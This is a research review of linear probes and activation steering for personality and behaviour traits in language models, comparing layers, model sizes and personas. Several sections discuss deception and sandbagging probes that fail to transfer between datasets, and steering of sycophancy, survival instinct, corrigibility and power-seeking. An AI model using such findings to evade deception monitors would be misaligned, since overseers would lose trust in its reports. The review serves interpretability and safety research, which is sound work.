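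But layer 2 is more selective only because its control accuracy is 6.0 points lower. It is slightly worse than layer 1 at predicting parts of speech and much worse at identifying words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one. Selectivity may therefore rise with depth only because later layers carry less information about individual words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task hardly resembles language. The task always gives "love" the same tag, although it can be a noun or a verb in English, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

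Trait researchers can't copy the method directly. Their statements rarely repeat, so if each one gets its own random label, any probe will score about 0.50 on new statements. The random labels have to be assigned by something that recurs, such as a topic or a last word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict success or failure from hidden states taken at different positions, and some positions succeed more often than others. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate but made it random which states were labelled successes. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling trait labels within each topic would likewise show how much of a trait probe's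 score comes from topic.

### Baselines that see only the text

A simpler check is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare it with the probe. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, did this for warmth and competence, two dimensions that psychologists often use to describe first impressions. They had Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B each write about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". They then gave each model its own messages without the trait names and used probes at every layer to predict whether the writer was meant to be warm or cold, and competent or incompetent.

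The best probes reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 75 to 90 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. At most depths they beat a bag-of-words classifier trained on the same messages. Probe scores rose quickly with depth, peaked before or around the middle layer and then slowly declined. The bag-of-words classifier scored nearly 20 points higher for warmth than for competence, probably because warmth shows more in word choice and competence more in style. So if early-layer probes scored the same on both traits, the warmth score would be weaker evidence that the probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

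A bag-of-words baseline is weak because it ignores word order, and even when a probe beats it, the comparison can't show what the probe is responding to. Deas and McKeown applied their probes to matched texts in African American Language and in mainstream white American English. The probes scored the African American Language versions lower on competence and, to a smaller extent, on warmth. The content was meant to be the same, so the probes were responding to the dialect itself or to a stereotype that the model associates with it. Such a stereotype would be a real and troubling fact about the model, but in either case the probes would not be measuring the writer's competence.

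### Moving to another dataset

A probe that relies on a quirk of its training data should fail on data without that quirk. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with deception probes, many of which fail.

An independent experimenter trained probes on five models with 1B to 9B parameters, using three datasets of responses from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On new examples from the dataset a probe was trained on, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. In the 30 tests that applied a probe to a different dataset, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

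Only 11 of the 30 scores were below 0.5, so some of the failures must have been severe. All five probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging responses backwards, with AUROCs from 0.157 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.273 in Gemma 2 9B. Reversing the scores would give 0.73 to 0.84, but someone running a monitor would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to reverse them. Format may be part of the cause, since the role-play data consists of free-form conversations and the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers. Even the 1B model's probe scored at least 0.99 when trained and tested on the sandbagging data. The small models were also only reading responses written by Llama 3.3 70B, not generating their own. Every probe was placed at a relative depth of about 0.28, the value used in the 70B study, so the experiment can't show whether another layer would transfer better.

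Natarajan and colleagues did vary the layer. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of four choices, then calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained:

| Choice | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the pair of honest and deceptive instructions) | 70.6% |
| Layer | 2.7% |
| Facts used as training statements | 2.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% |
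| Unexplained | 23.6% |

The wording of the instructions explained 26 times as much of the variation as the choice of layer. That ratio depends on how widely each was varied, and the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of the model's 42, which run from about the middle to three-quarters of the way up. Layer choice could have explained much more had they included layer 2, so the result doesn't show that depth hardly matters. Still, a difference of a few layers between two deception studies means little if they also used different prompts.

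The researchers take the result as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive, since changing the facts made little difference and changing the instructions made a large one. The same pattern would appear if the probes detected the wording of the instructions. Testing the probes on other datasets should help decide between these explanations, but the results are uneven. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Probes trained with the standard instruction pair averaged 0.689 across the ten and scored 0.374 on lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. They also tended to flag harmless fiction. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice using the same datasets on which they report the scores.

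### When the model plays someone else

Even a probe that has found the right direction may stop working if that direction changes. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight models with 4B to 70B parameters to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They measured where 9,493 common words fell on axes such as good–bad and liberal–conservative, rebuilding the axes for each persona.

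In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, whether a word leaned liberal was almost unrelated to whether it leaned good (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words that leaned liberal also tended to lean good (0.75). Under the conservative persona, they tended to lean bad (−0.79).

The same probe can give different readings for the same statement when the model's persona changes. Kozlowski and colleagues trained truth and morality probes on uncontroversial statements without any persona, then tested them under a liberal and a conservative persona. With one exception, the probes stayed about as accurate on ordinary statements under both personas. But for moral positions that conservatives usually hold, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the type of probe, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

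These gaps were close to zero in the early layers and emerged at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The estimate is coarse because the researchers saved only every fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which gives one reading per eighth of its depth. They also took their readings at the last token of the prompt, while the persona instruction comes at the start, so some of the delay may reflect the number of layers attention needs to carry the information there. The result also doesn't show where the model first represents the persona. For example, a model may represent by layer 5 that it is playing a conservative, while its judgement of gun ownership may change only at layer 15.

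The study covers political personas rather than personality traits, but *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports a similar effect for traits such as assertiveness. Extracting each trait's direction again under different personas showed consistent differences in the directions and in how well probes worked. Results from a layer sweep of the default assistant may therefore not apply when the same model adopts a persona.

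Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to use personas to improve probes. Following the method that Lu and colleagues used to locate the default assistant, they had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They then gave the probe only each response's positions along those three directions. They repeated this with flatterers and blunt critics to detect sycophancy.

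On most pairs of different datasets, these probes transferred better than probes on the full activations. Some did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, perhaps because the discarded numbers held information that was useful only on that dataset. A probe with only three inputs can also memorise less of its training data, which could itself improve transfer, so the researchers compared their directions with random ones and with the main directions of the training data. The improvement for any single pair is uncertain. On the smallest test set, which has 22 examples, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.10. The researchers used only one layer per model, halfway up, so we don't yet know at which depth persona coordinates transfer best.

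### Labels from the model's own choices

A stronger design avoids instructions and ready-made statements, and takes its labels from what the model does. Gilg and colleagues showed models two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and recorded which one the model chose to complete. They randomised the order, so the label "Task A" carried no information about preference. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each task. In an earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the probability of choosing task A over task B is

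$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\mu$ is a task's utility and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. A task with a utility 1 higher than another's wins 84% of the time. The probe then had to predict $\mu$ from the activations for one task on its own, at the end of the user's message. For new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the measured utilities in Gemma 3 27B and 0.943 in Qwen 3.5 122B.

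This removes the instruction and the answer letter as shortcuts, but the probe could still use the topic. Gemma likes maths and dislikes harmful requests, so a probe could do well just by recognising a maths problem. It would then be reading descriptive information (what the task is), while the researchers were looking for evaluative information (how much the model favours the task).

They first tested this by training on 13 topics and predicting utilities in the fourteenth. The correlation fell only to 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen. A probe on the output of a separate 8B text encoder, which represents what a text is about, did worse in both cases, and its disadvantage grew on new topics. The earlier report has figures for a smaller text encoder and for Gemma's base model, both predicting the instruct model's preferences on new topics:

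| Probe trained on | Correlation on new topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, instruct | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 0.63 |
| Small text encoder | 0.35 |

The base model's activations predicted the instruct model's preferences fairly well, even though the base model hadn't been through the training that shaped them. So the probe can probably still use some descriptive information even when the topic changes.

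A high score on an ordinary test is weak evidence that a probe reads the trait itself. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations at layer 32, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Accuracy on familiar topics barely fell, but accuracy on new topics collapsed after the first removal. Many directions could predict preferences from topic-specific clues, but only the original probe's direction generalised.

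The researchers also kept the task fixed and changed the model's preferences with instructions such as "you adore cheese". Changes in the probe's score for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. A probe could partly achieve this by matching the word "cheese" in the instruction and the task. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt expressed a love of cheese and a dislike of maths and the task was a maths problem about cheese, which is harder to explain by word matching.

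The most demanding test used an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The researchers compared replies that carried out harmful requests with replies to harmless versions of the same requests. In Gemma, the probe scored the harmful replies 4.52 lower than the harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher for the evil character. The difference in the text encoder's scores shrank from −3.23 for the default assistant to −1.01 for the evil character but stayed negative, so the text of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal. However, the probe's scores reversed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap narrowed without reversing. The text encoder's scores for true and false statements also did reverse when the instruction was to lie. The evidence for an evaluative direction is good in Gemma and suggestive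 in Qwen.

Transfer between characters is also partial. In Gemma, the evil character's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the assistant's, yet the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.243. The earlier report found −0.16 for the same character with a slightly different set-up, so this result is fragile. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights instead of describing it in a prompt, transfer was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05).

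In Gemma, which has 62 layers, the correlation is already about 0.6 at layer 2, rises smoothly to a plateau at layers 26 to 35 (relative depths of 0.42 to 0.56), and then declines slowly. But the early probes' directions are nearly perpendicular to the later ones, and the early probes predict poorly when applied to later activations. From about layer 26 on, the directions largely agree. A plausible explanation is that the early probes mostly read topic and the later ones mostly read preference. In Qwen, the best layer was at a relative depth of 0.79, so the peak isn't always in the middle.

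### Which findings about depth hold up

Signals that appear in early layers are the weakest evidence that a probe is reading the trait itself. The early rise that Ju and colleagues report could come entirely from the trait names in the prompt, and the early plateau that Harada and Hamada report could come entirely from the vocabulary of the questionnaire. The preference probe's 0.6 at layer 2 could also come from the wording of the prompt.

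The evidence that probes can read traits in the middle of the model is stronger. Deas and McKeown's probes beat a word count there, and Gilg and colleagues' probe for Gemma passed its tests on new topics at layer 32, just past halfway. It is less clear that the middle is better than the layers above it. When Gilg and colleagues tested probes across seven characters in Gemma, the average correlation stayed at about 0.44 from layer 25 to layer 53, or from 40% to 85% of the way up. The peak they found on ordinary test data did not appear in these transfer tests.

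Across eight models from four families, personas start to change other judgements at a relative depth of 0.4 to 0.5, though this result covers only political personas. No layer stands out for deception. A probe at the same layer can reach an AUROC close to 1 on one dataset and rank the examples in another backwards, and the wording of the training instructions affects the results far more than moving the probe from the middle of the model to three-quarters of the way up.

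## Is the layer where a trait is easiest to read also the layer where it can be changed?

Often it isn't. In models of 7B to 8B parameters, probes can read many traits from the first third of the layers to the last, but adding a trait vector changes the model's answers most at only a few neighbouring layers. These layers are near the middle of some models and about two-thirds of the way up another. In one experiment, researchers made the probes at every layer detect a new personality, but for one pair of traits the model's replies almost never showed it.

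### How a steering sweep works

A steering sweep repeats one intervention at each layer in turn. The researcher first builds a steering vector for every layer, usually the difference in means between answers that match a trait and answers that don't. Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced this recipe in 2023 under the name contrastive activation addition. The researcher then gives the model a new question, adds the vector to the residual stream at a single layer,

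$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

and lets the remaining layers run on the altered stream. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the trait. After recording how far the answers shift, the researcher moves on to the next layer and its vector.

The same $\alpha$ can be a hard push at one layer and a feeble one at another, because the stream gets longer with depth. Suppose it has a length of 5 at layer 4 and 50 at layer 28, and the steering vector has a length of 2 at both. Adding the vector changes the stream by 40% at layer 4 and by 4% at layer 28, so the early layer will look more responsive even if both are equally sensitive to a change of a given percentage. The error can also go the other way, since trait vectors tend to get longer with depth too. *How Far Can You Steer?* therefore defines a relative strength,

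$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha| \, \lVert v_\ell \rVert}{r_\ell}$$

where $r_\ell$ is the average length of the unsteered stream at that layer. In the example, a relative strength of 0.2 needs an $\alpha$ of 0.5 at layer 4 and 5 at layer 28.

### Where steering works best

*How Far Can You Steer?* scanned every layer of four instruct models for seven behaviours, five of them from Anthropic's model-written evaluations. Each question had two possible answers, and the score was the probability the model gave to the one that matched the behaviour. The scan compared an $\alpha$ of 1 with an $\alpha$ of −1 at every layer. It then tried nine strengths between −2 and 2 on the nine layers around the best one, and picked the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions:

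| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| Range of relative depth | 0.35–0.42 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.63–0.70 |

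Layer numbers start at 0, and relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of the last layer. The first three models have 32 layers each, and layer 13 was best in 15 of their 21 combinations. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers, and its band starts above the highest layer chosen in any of the other models, in both layer number and relative depth.

Some of the differences in chosen layer between behaviours may be noise. The choice for corrigibility rested on 68 questions, so its move from layer 13 to 14 in Llama 3.1 means little. Sycophancy had 300 questions, which makes its layer 16 in the same model more credible. At the chosen layers, the average gain in probability was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, while random vectors of the same length produced almost no gain. But the paper retested only the chosen layers, so the ranking of neighbouring layers is less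 certain than the size of the effect.

A bigger limitation is that the scan used raw values of $\alpha$, so a layer could have scored best partly because its vectors were long relative to its residual stream. A separate experiment in the same paper held the relative strength at 0.2, steered one behaviour at a time at seven depths, and measured how much the other six behaviours changed. The average side effect was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 (layer 13 in a 32-layer model) and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, the nearest of which was about three layers away. Layer 13's influence therefore doesn't come only from stronger steering. However, these figures measure side effects rather than intended effects, and they pool all four models even though Qwen2.5 responds best at a different depth.

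*Persona vectors* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an automated pipeline that builds trait vectors from free text. The pipeline takes the name and description of a trait such as evil or sycophancy, generates prompts that bring out opposite behaviours, and subtracts the activations for one set of replies from those for the other. The researchers tested the vectors by steering Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The evil vector made a model talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

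In Qwen, the strongest effects came at layer 20, just above the range of layers found using multiple-choice questions on the same model, so two quite different kinds of vector led to roughly the same layers. The same vectors can also be used as probes. Anthropic found that the evil vector was already active on the prompt when the model was about to give an evil reply.

### Does a probe's peak point to the right layer?

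An independent experimenter compared the two kinds of layer in Qwen2.5 7B. The experimenter used pairs of opposite system prompts to switch sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking on and off, and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two conditions apart. The probes separated them most clearly at layer 21 for sycophancy and layer 20 for the other two traits. To find the layers that the behaviour depends on, the experimenter then compressed one layer at a time to 2 bits per weight, which damages the layer badly, and counted how often the model still picked the answer that matched the trait. A science quiz with prompts of the same length served as the control.

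Compressing early and middle layers weakened the traits most, but it usually lowered the quiz score just as much. For agreeableness and risk-seeking, the quiz score fell at least as much as the trait whichever layer was compressed. Sycophancy fell much more than the quiz score in two cases. Compressing layer 19 cut sycophantic answers from 97% to 55%, a drop of 42 points, while the quiz score fell 17 points. Compressing only the MLP of layer 18 cut them to 44%, a drop of 53 points, while the quiz score fell 25.

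The experimenter also ranked the attention and MLP parts of all the layers by how much more they hurt sycophancy than the quiz:

| Part | Excess damage to sycophancy, in points |
|---|---|
| Layer 18, MLP | 28 |
| Layer 14, attention | 25 |
| Layer 13, attention | 12 |
| Layer 12, attention | 9 |
| Layer 16, attention | 8 |

The experimenter concluded that the model uses personality traits about six layers before the layer where they are easiest to read, based on the distance between the attention in layer 14 and the probes' peaks. That figure is weakly supported because it rests on sycophancy alone, as the other two traits gave nothing to measure. The most damaging part is also in layer 18, only three layers below the peak. With about 150 questions per score, the order of the top two parts could easily change.

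Damage shows which layers help to produce the behaviour, whereas steering shows where a change in the signal has the most effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* found layer 18 best for steering sycophancy in the same model. Together, the two studies suggest that attention in layers 12 to 16 helps to build the signal, that steering works best around layer 18, and that a probe reads the signal most clearly around layer 21. The best layers for steering and reading would then be about three layers apart.

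For syntax, the experimenter found no such gap. A probe for parts of speech worked best at layer 2, and damaging late layers did not affect that signal. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because layer 2 is computed before layer 15, so damage to layer 15 cannot alter activations at layer 2. In earlier work by the same person, compression that spared the layers with the best probe scores kept accuracy at 99% to 100%, while compressing all layers equally to the same average size reduced it to 16% to 41%. So for a task such as picking out names in a text, probe scores were a good guide to which layers to protect.

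Over a larger set of traits, layers that separate a trait well do tend to be layers where steering works. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built steering vectors for 38 datasets, 26 of them about personas, in six models of 3B to 14B parameters. At each layer they computed a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$SNR = \frac{\lVert \mu^+ - \mu^- \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

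which is the squared distance between the two groups' averages divided by the total variance inside the groups. They measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the matching answer as $\alpha$ increased. The two had a correlation of 0.76.

Someone choosing a layer for a trait needs to know whether this holds across layers within a single dataset. When Bhattarai and Alhanai removed the average differences between datasets, the correlation was still 0.74, though only 0.56 when they compared ranks. Some of this correlation may be an artefact of vector length. If a difference vector keeps its natural length, it is longer where the averages are further apart, so the same $\alpha$ changes the activations more at the layers with a high ratio. Repeating the experiment with the relative strength held fixed would show how much of the correlation remains.

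The ratio may still be a better guide to steering than probe accuracy, because it keeps changing across layers where probe accuracy has already reached its maximum.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the same layer worked for both reading a trait and changing it. They compared models before and after further training on a narrow topic, such as risky financial advice. For each pair, they averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web pages. They used the middle layer, where they expected the richest representations. An AI agent with access to the results could usually work out the training topic. Adding the difference to the trained model's activations made the model write in the style of its training data, even when the prompt asked for a joke about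 a barista.

They also tested whether three of the trained models relied on this direction. They replaced each model's activation along the direction with the value from the untrained version, and all three got worse at predicting their training texts. So the signal in the middle layer could be read, could change behaviour, and was used by these models. However, narrow training seems to leave unusually strong traces. The researchers found few or none after ordinary chat training, so the same may not hold for an everyday trait such as agreeableness.

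### Changing the reading without changing the behaviour

Harada and Hamada intervened in Llama 3 8B at layer 16, where their probe for the Big Five was most accurate. They took the 30% of that layer's MLP neurons most selective for a target trait (about 4,300) and raised each to the 99th percentile of its values on that trait's statements. They also lowered the neurons for the statement's true trait to the 1st percentile of their values on other statements. The two edits worked best together. Raising neurons moved the probe's reading to the target with hardly any side effects, whereas lowering neurons alone mostly moved the reading to traits other than the target.

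But when Harada and Hamada edited only layer 16, the label the model wrote almost never switched to the target trait. To change it more often, they had to edit 30% of the neurons in the whole model, about 138,000.

The probe's task was easy because the edited neurons write directly into the vector it reads, and Harada and Hamada had selected those neurons for distinguishing the same 60 statements. Before the model writes a label, the signal must pass through the remaining layers, which can also use what the layers below 16 contributed. Layer 16 was the only layer they edited on its own, so another single layer might have worked better.

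Ju and colleagues intervened at every layer. They used each layer's probe as a target and moved the activation just far enough for the probe to give the new personality a chosen probability $\hat{p}$:

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(\hat{p}) - b_\ell - w_\ell \cdot h_\ell}{\lVert w_\ell \rVert} \cdot \frac{w_\ell}{\lVert w_\ell \rVert}$$

In the model with two-number vectors, the probe had weights (1, −1), and a disagreeable sentence at (1, 2) scored −1. A probability of 0.88 requires a score of 2, so the edit adds (1.5, −1.5), which moves the sentence to (2.5, 0.5). Ju and colleagues made this kind of edit for every token of the reply, skipping a layer whenever its probe's classification was already correct. During these edits, the system prompt told the model to keep its original personality.

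After such edits, every probe should detect the target personality at every layer. A separate classifier then classified the finished text. The edits turned neurotic replies into agreeable ones in only 1.7% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the model, while a baseline that used examples in the prompt succeeded in 7% to 13%. The edits turned agreeable replies into neurotic ones in 45% of cases in Llama 2 7B Chat and 49% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

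Ju and colleagues attribute the hard conversions to the large distance between neuroticism and agreeableness in the middle layers. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same whichever trait is the starting point, while the success rates differ. The method may also be a cause, because the probes were trained on the last token of the prompt but the edits changed the tokens of the reply, where the same direction may not mean the same thing. Whatever the cause, a probe that was nearly perfect on its own test gave the researchers little control over one of the conversions, even when they could edit every layer.

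*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* shows a similar split between probing and steering in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Frising and Balcells took directions from the last token of the prompt. These worked well as probes, but the one for extraversion did not reliably steer the model. The extraversion direction from the average over the prompt steered best, and the one from the average over the reply steered less consistently.

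In these tests, Frising and Balcells added the vectors at all 80 layers at once. They also tried injecting them at different layers and, unlike the persona-vectors researchers, saw no systematic difference. This is only weak evidence that depth doesn't matter in a 70B model, because they give no figures by layer and differences between layers are hard to see where the overall effect is small.

### Multiple choice and free text

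How changeable a trait looks also depends on the test. Frising and Balcells showed Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. As they increased the strength of their steering vectors, its choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the same vectors had no effect. The researchers also read the model's open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision, and saw little change, though they had no precise measure of extraversion in free writing.

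A multiple-choice question can register a tiny push. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a small nudge changes its choice, while an essay about a difficult decision would hardly differ. *How Far Can You Steer?* took its chosen layers and strengths from two-answer questions to free text, where another language model scored the replies from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
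|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination increased whichever way the vector pointed, which looks more like general disruption than control.

The experimenter who compressed Qwen2.5 7B found the same problem with medical advice. They took the difference in activations between a normal model and one trained to give bad advice, then added it to the normal model at layer 15, scaled to half the length of the model's residual stream. This eliminated the model's preference for safe answers on multiple-choice questions, while a random vector of the same length left most of it intact. But most of the safe behaviour remained when the model wrote its own answers. It gave 9 safe answers to 15 questions, compared with 14 without steering and 12 with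 the random vector. The layer that works best on multiple-choice questions may therefore not be the best one for changing what a model writes.

### Why a late layer can be readable but hard to use

A probe applies its own weights to an activation, and the model's later layers apply different ones. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha J_\ell v_\ell$$

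where $J_\ell$, the Jacobian, lists how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation at layer $\ell$. The probe's weights appear nowhere in this formula. In the two-number model, suppose the later layers used only the sum of the two numbers. Adding (1, −1) would then raise the probe's score by 2 and leave the output exactly as it was.

A steering vector can even have the opposite of its intended effect. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the directions in which a small change to a steering vector has the largest and most erratic effect on the output. These directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length, but steering along that part alone moved most inputs the wrong way in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Removing it improved free-text steering in all 25 conditions tested.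 In a test that looked only at the first word of the reply, the complete vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour at most of the layers tried in three of the four tasks. The vectors came from just 20 pairs of examples, so larger datasets may give more reliable ones.

One likely reason that steering works better in the middle of a model than at the end is that by a late layer the model has already used the trait. For example, if the sycophantic answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, a sycophancy vector favours neither letter, so the model has to combine it with the question to work out which letter to give. Adding the vector at layer 13 is early enough for that. If the residual stream already contains a strong signal for "B" by layer 25, adding more sycophancy there no longer changes the letter, although a probe can still read the trait at that layer.

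Another likely reason is that the information has spread by then. Attention has copied it to other tokens, and MLPs have turned it into other signals, such as a preference for polite words. Changing one direction at one late layer leaves those copies and signals in place. Early layers have the opposite problem, because the vector there mostly reflects individual words and the model hasn't yet computed what the sentence implies. The best place to intervene would then be just after the trait has formed and before the model uses it.

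A comparison between two studies fits this account. In Ju and colleagues' probes for three personalities, V-information in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reaches its ceiling in layers 12 to 15, and *How Far Can You Steer?* found the best steering layers at 12 to 16. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the probes keep improving slightly until layers 16 to 19, and the best steering layers are 17 to 19. The agreement is only suggestive, because the studies cover different traits and Qwen's probes had already reached 98% of the ceiling four layers earlier.

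The experiment at equal relative strength shows that the size of the push doesn't fully account for the advantage of the middle layers. Bhattarai and Alhanai used artificial activations with a known trait direction to study why separation predicts steering. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means recovered that direction. This supports the idea that steering fails where the vector estimates the trait poorly, but the artificial data had no layers, so the result can't explain the effect of depth.

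Azizi and colleagues measured the response of the later layers directly, though at only three layers for each model and task. In seven of 12 cases, the response was most even across directions at the middle layer of the three, compared with about four expected by chance. This is weak evidence in favour of middle layers, especially since the three layers for one task in Mistral were 19, 20 and 21, which hardly differ in depth.

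There is better evidence that traits are spread over many parts of the model. Harada and Hamada needed edits throughout Llama 3 8B to change its labels. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off single attention heads in layer 19 or slices of the MLP in layer 18 lowered sycophancy by at most 3 points. Switching off a set of 12 such units, most of them attention heads in layers 10 to 16, lowered sycophancy by 19 points and the quiz score by 3.

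None of these studies tested whether late steering fails because the model has already used the trait signal by then. A researcher could test this by adding the sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B and removing whatever remains along that direction at layer 20. If the answer stayed sycophantic, the layers in between would already have used the signal to determine the answer.

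## Do 8B and 70B models carry traits at the same relative depth?

The most direct comparison comes from a steering experiment on Llama 3, in which the best layer was 15 of 32 in the 8B model and 29 of 80 in the 70B model. The best layer was therefore at a shallower relative depth in the larger model, about 36% compared with 47%. The experiment measured where adding a vector changes the model's answers, so it doesn't show where a probe could detect the traits.

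### The Llama 3 comparison

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered the instruct versions of both models. Their targets included the Big Five, political bias, honesty, corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking. They took the questions from Anthropic's model-written evaluations and built the vectors by contrastive activation addition. In one power-seeking question, the model has to say whether it agrees that more power would help it achieve its objectives. They steered one layer at a time, with a strength of 1 or −1, and measured how steering changed the number of test questions the model answered in line with the trait.

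The best layer is at a relative depth of 15/32 = 0.47 in the 8B model and 29/80 = 0.36 in the 70B model. Using the 8B model's relative depth to predict the best layer in the 70B model gives a position between layers 37 and 38, about 8 layers too high. Using its layer number gives layer 15, which is 14 layers too low. A constant relative depth therefore fits better than a constant layer number, but it still doesn't fit well.

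An earlier sweep found peaks at a more consistent relative depth. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B towards and away from refusing harmful requests, again trying every layer. The effect peaked at about 0.4 times the number of layers, which is roughly layer 13 of 32, 16 of 40 and 32 of 80. This figure is too coarse to rule out a shift like the one in Llama 3, since peaks at 0.44 in the 7B model and 0.37 in the 70B model would both round to 0.4. The two studies also share an author and a method, so they are not fully independent.

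Ali and colleagues found that steering had less effect in larger models. They fitted the peak effect $y$ to the number of parameters $x$, which appears to be in billions:

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

This gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit three points closely whatever the true relationship is. Hao and colleagues found about the same maximum effect in Llama 3 8B and 70B when they let the strength vary. The decline in Llama 2 may therefore partly mean that the larger models needed a higher strength.

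### How reliable are layers 15 and 29?

Hao and colleagues say they chose a steering strength of ±1 arbitrarily, because they expected the pattern to hold at other reasonable strengths. Their own sweep of strengths suggests that ±1 is relatively weaker in the 70B model. Positive steering raised the share of matching answers at strengths up to about 2 in the 8B model and up to about 6 in the 70B model, and the 70B curve looked like the 8B curve stretched along the strength axis. If that is the right reading, a strength of 1 in the 8B model would correspond to about 3 in the 70B model.

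Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, make even that uncertain. At a steering strength of 2, with vectors made from at least five examples, the 8B model's score rose by 2% to 4%, while the 70B model's fell by 7% to 14%. By that measure, the same strength disturbed the larger model more.

Using the same steering strength at every layer can also change which layer works best, because the residual stream and the steering vectors both tend to get longer with depth. If the stream grows faster than the vectors in the 70B model, a strength of 1 pushes less at layer 38 than at layer 29, and the peak will come earlier for that reason alone. The researchers leave the ratio between the two lengths to future work.

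The two numbers are also averages over all the behaviours. In each model, the largest change in matching answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across behaviours, so a few strongly affected traits can determine the average. Suppose steering changes power-seeking by 30 points at layer 27 and 20 points at layer 37, and changes agreeableness by 5 points at layer 27 and 10 points at layer 37. The average is 17.5 points at layer 27 and 15 at layer 37, so layer 27 appears best even though it is worse for agreeableness. An appendix plots the behaviours separately, but the paper names a best layer only for the average.

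Hao and colleagues also acknowledge a ceiling effect. If a model already answers honestly 95% of the time, steering can raise that by at most 5 percentage points. This could affect the comparison between sizes if the two models have different default traits. For example, if the 8B model answered honestly 70% of the time and the 70B model 95%, honesty could contribute a lot to the 8B average for positive steering and hardly anything to the 70B average. The best layers for the two models would then partly reflect different traits.

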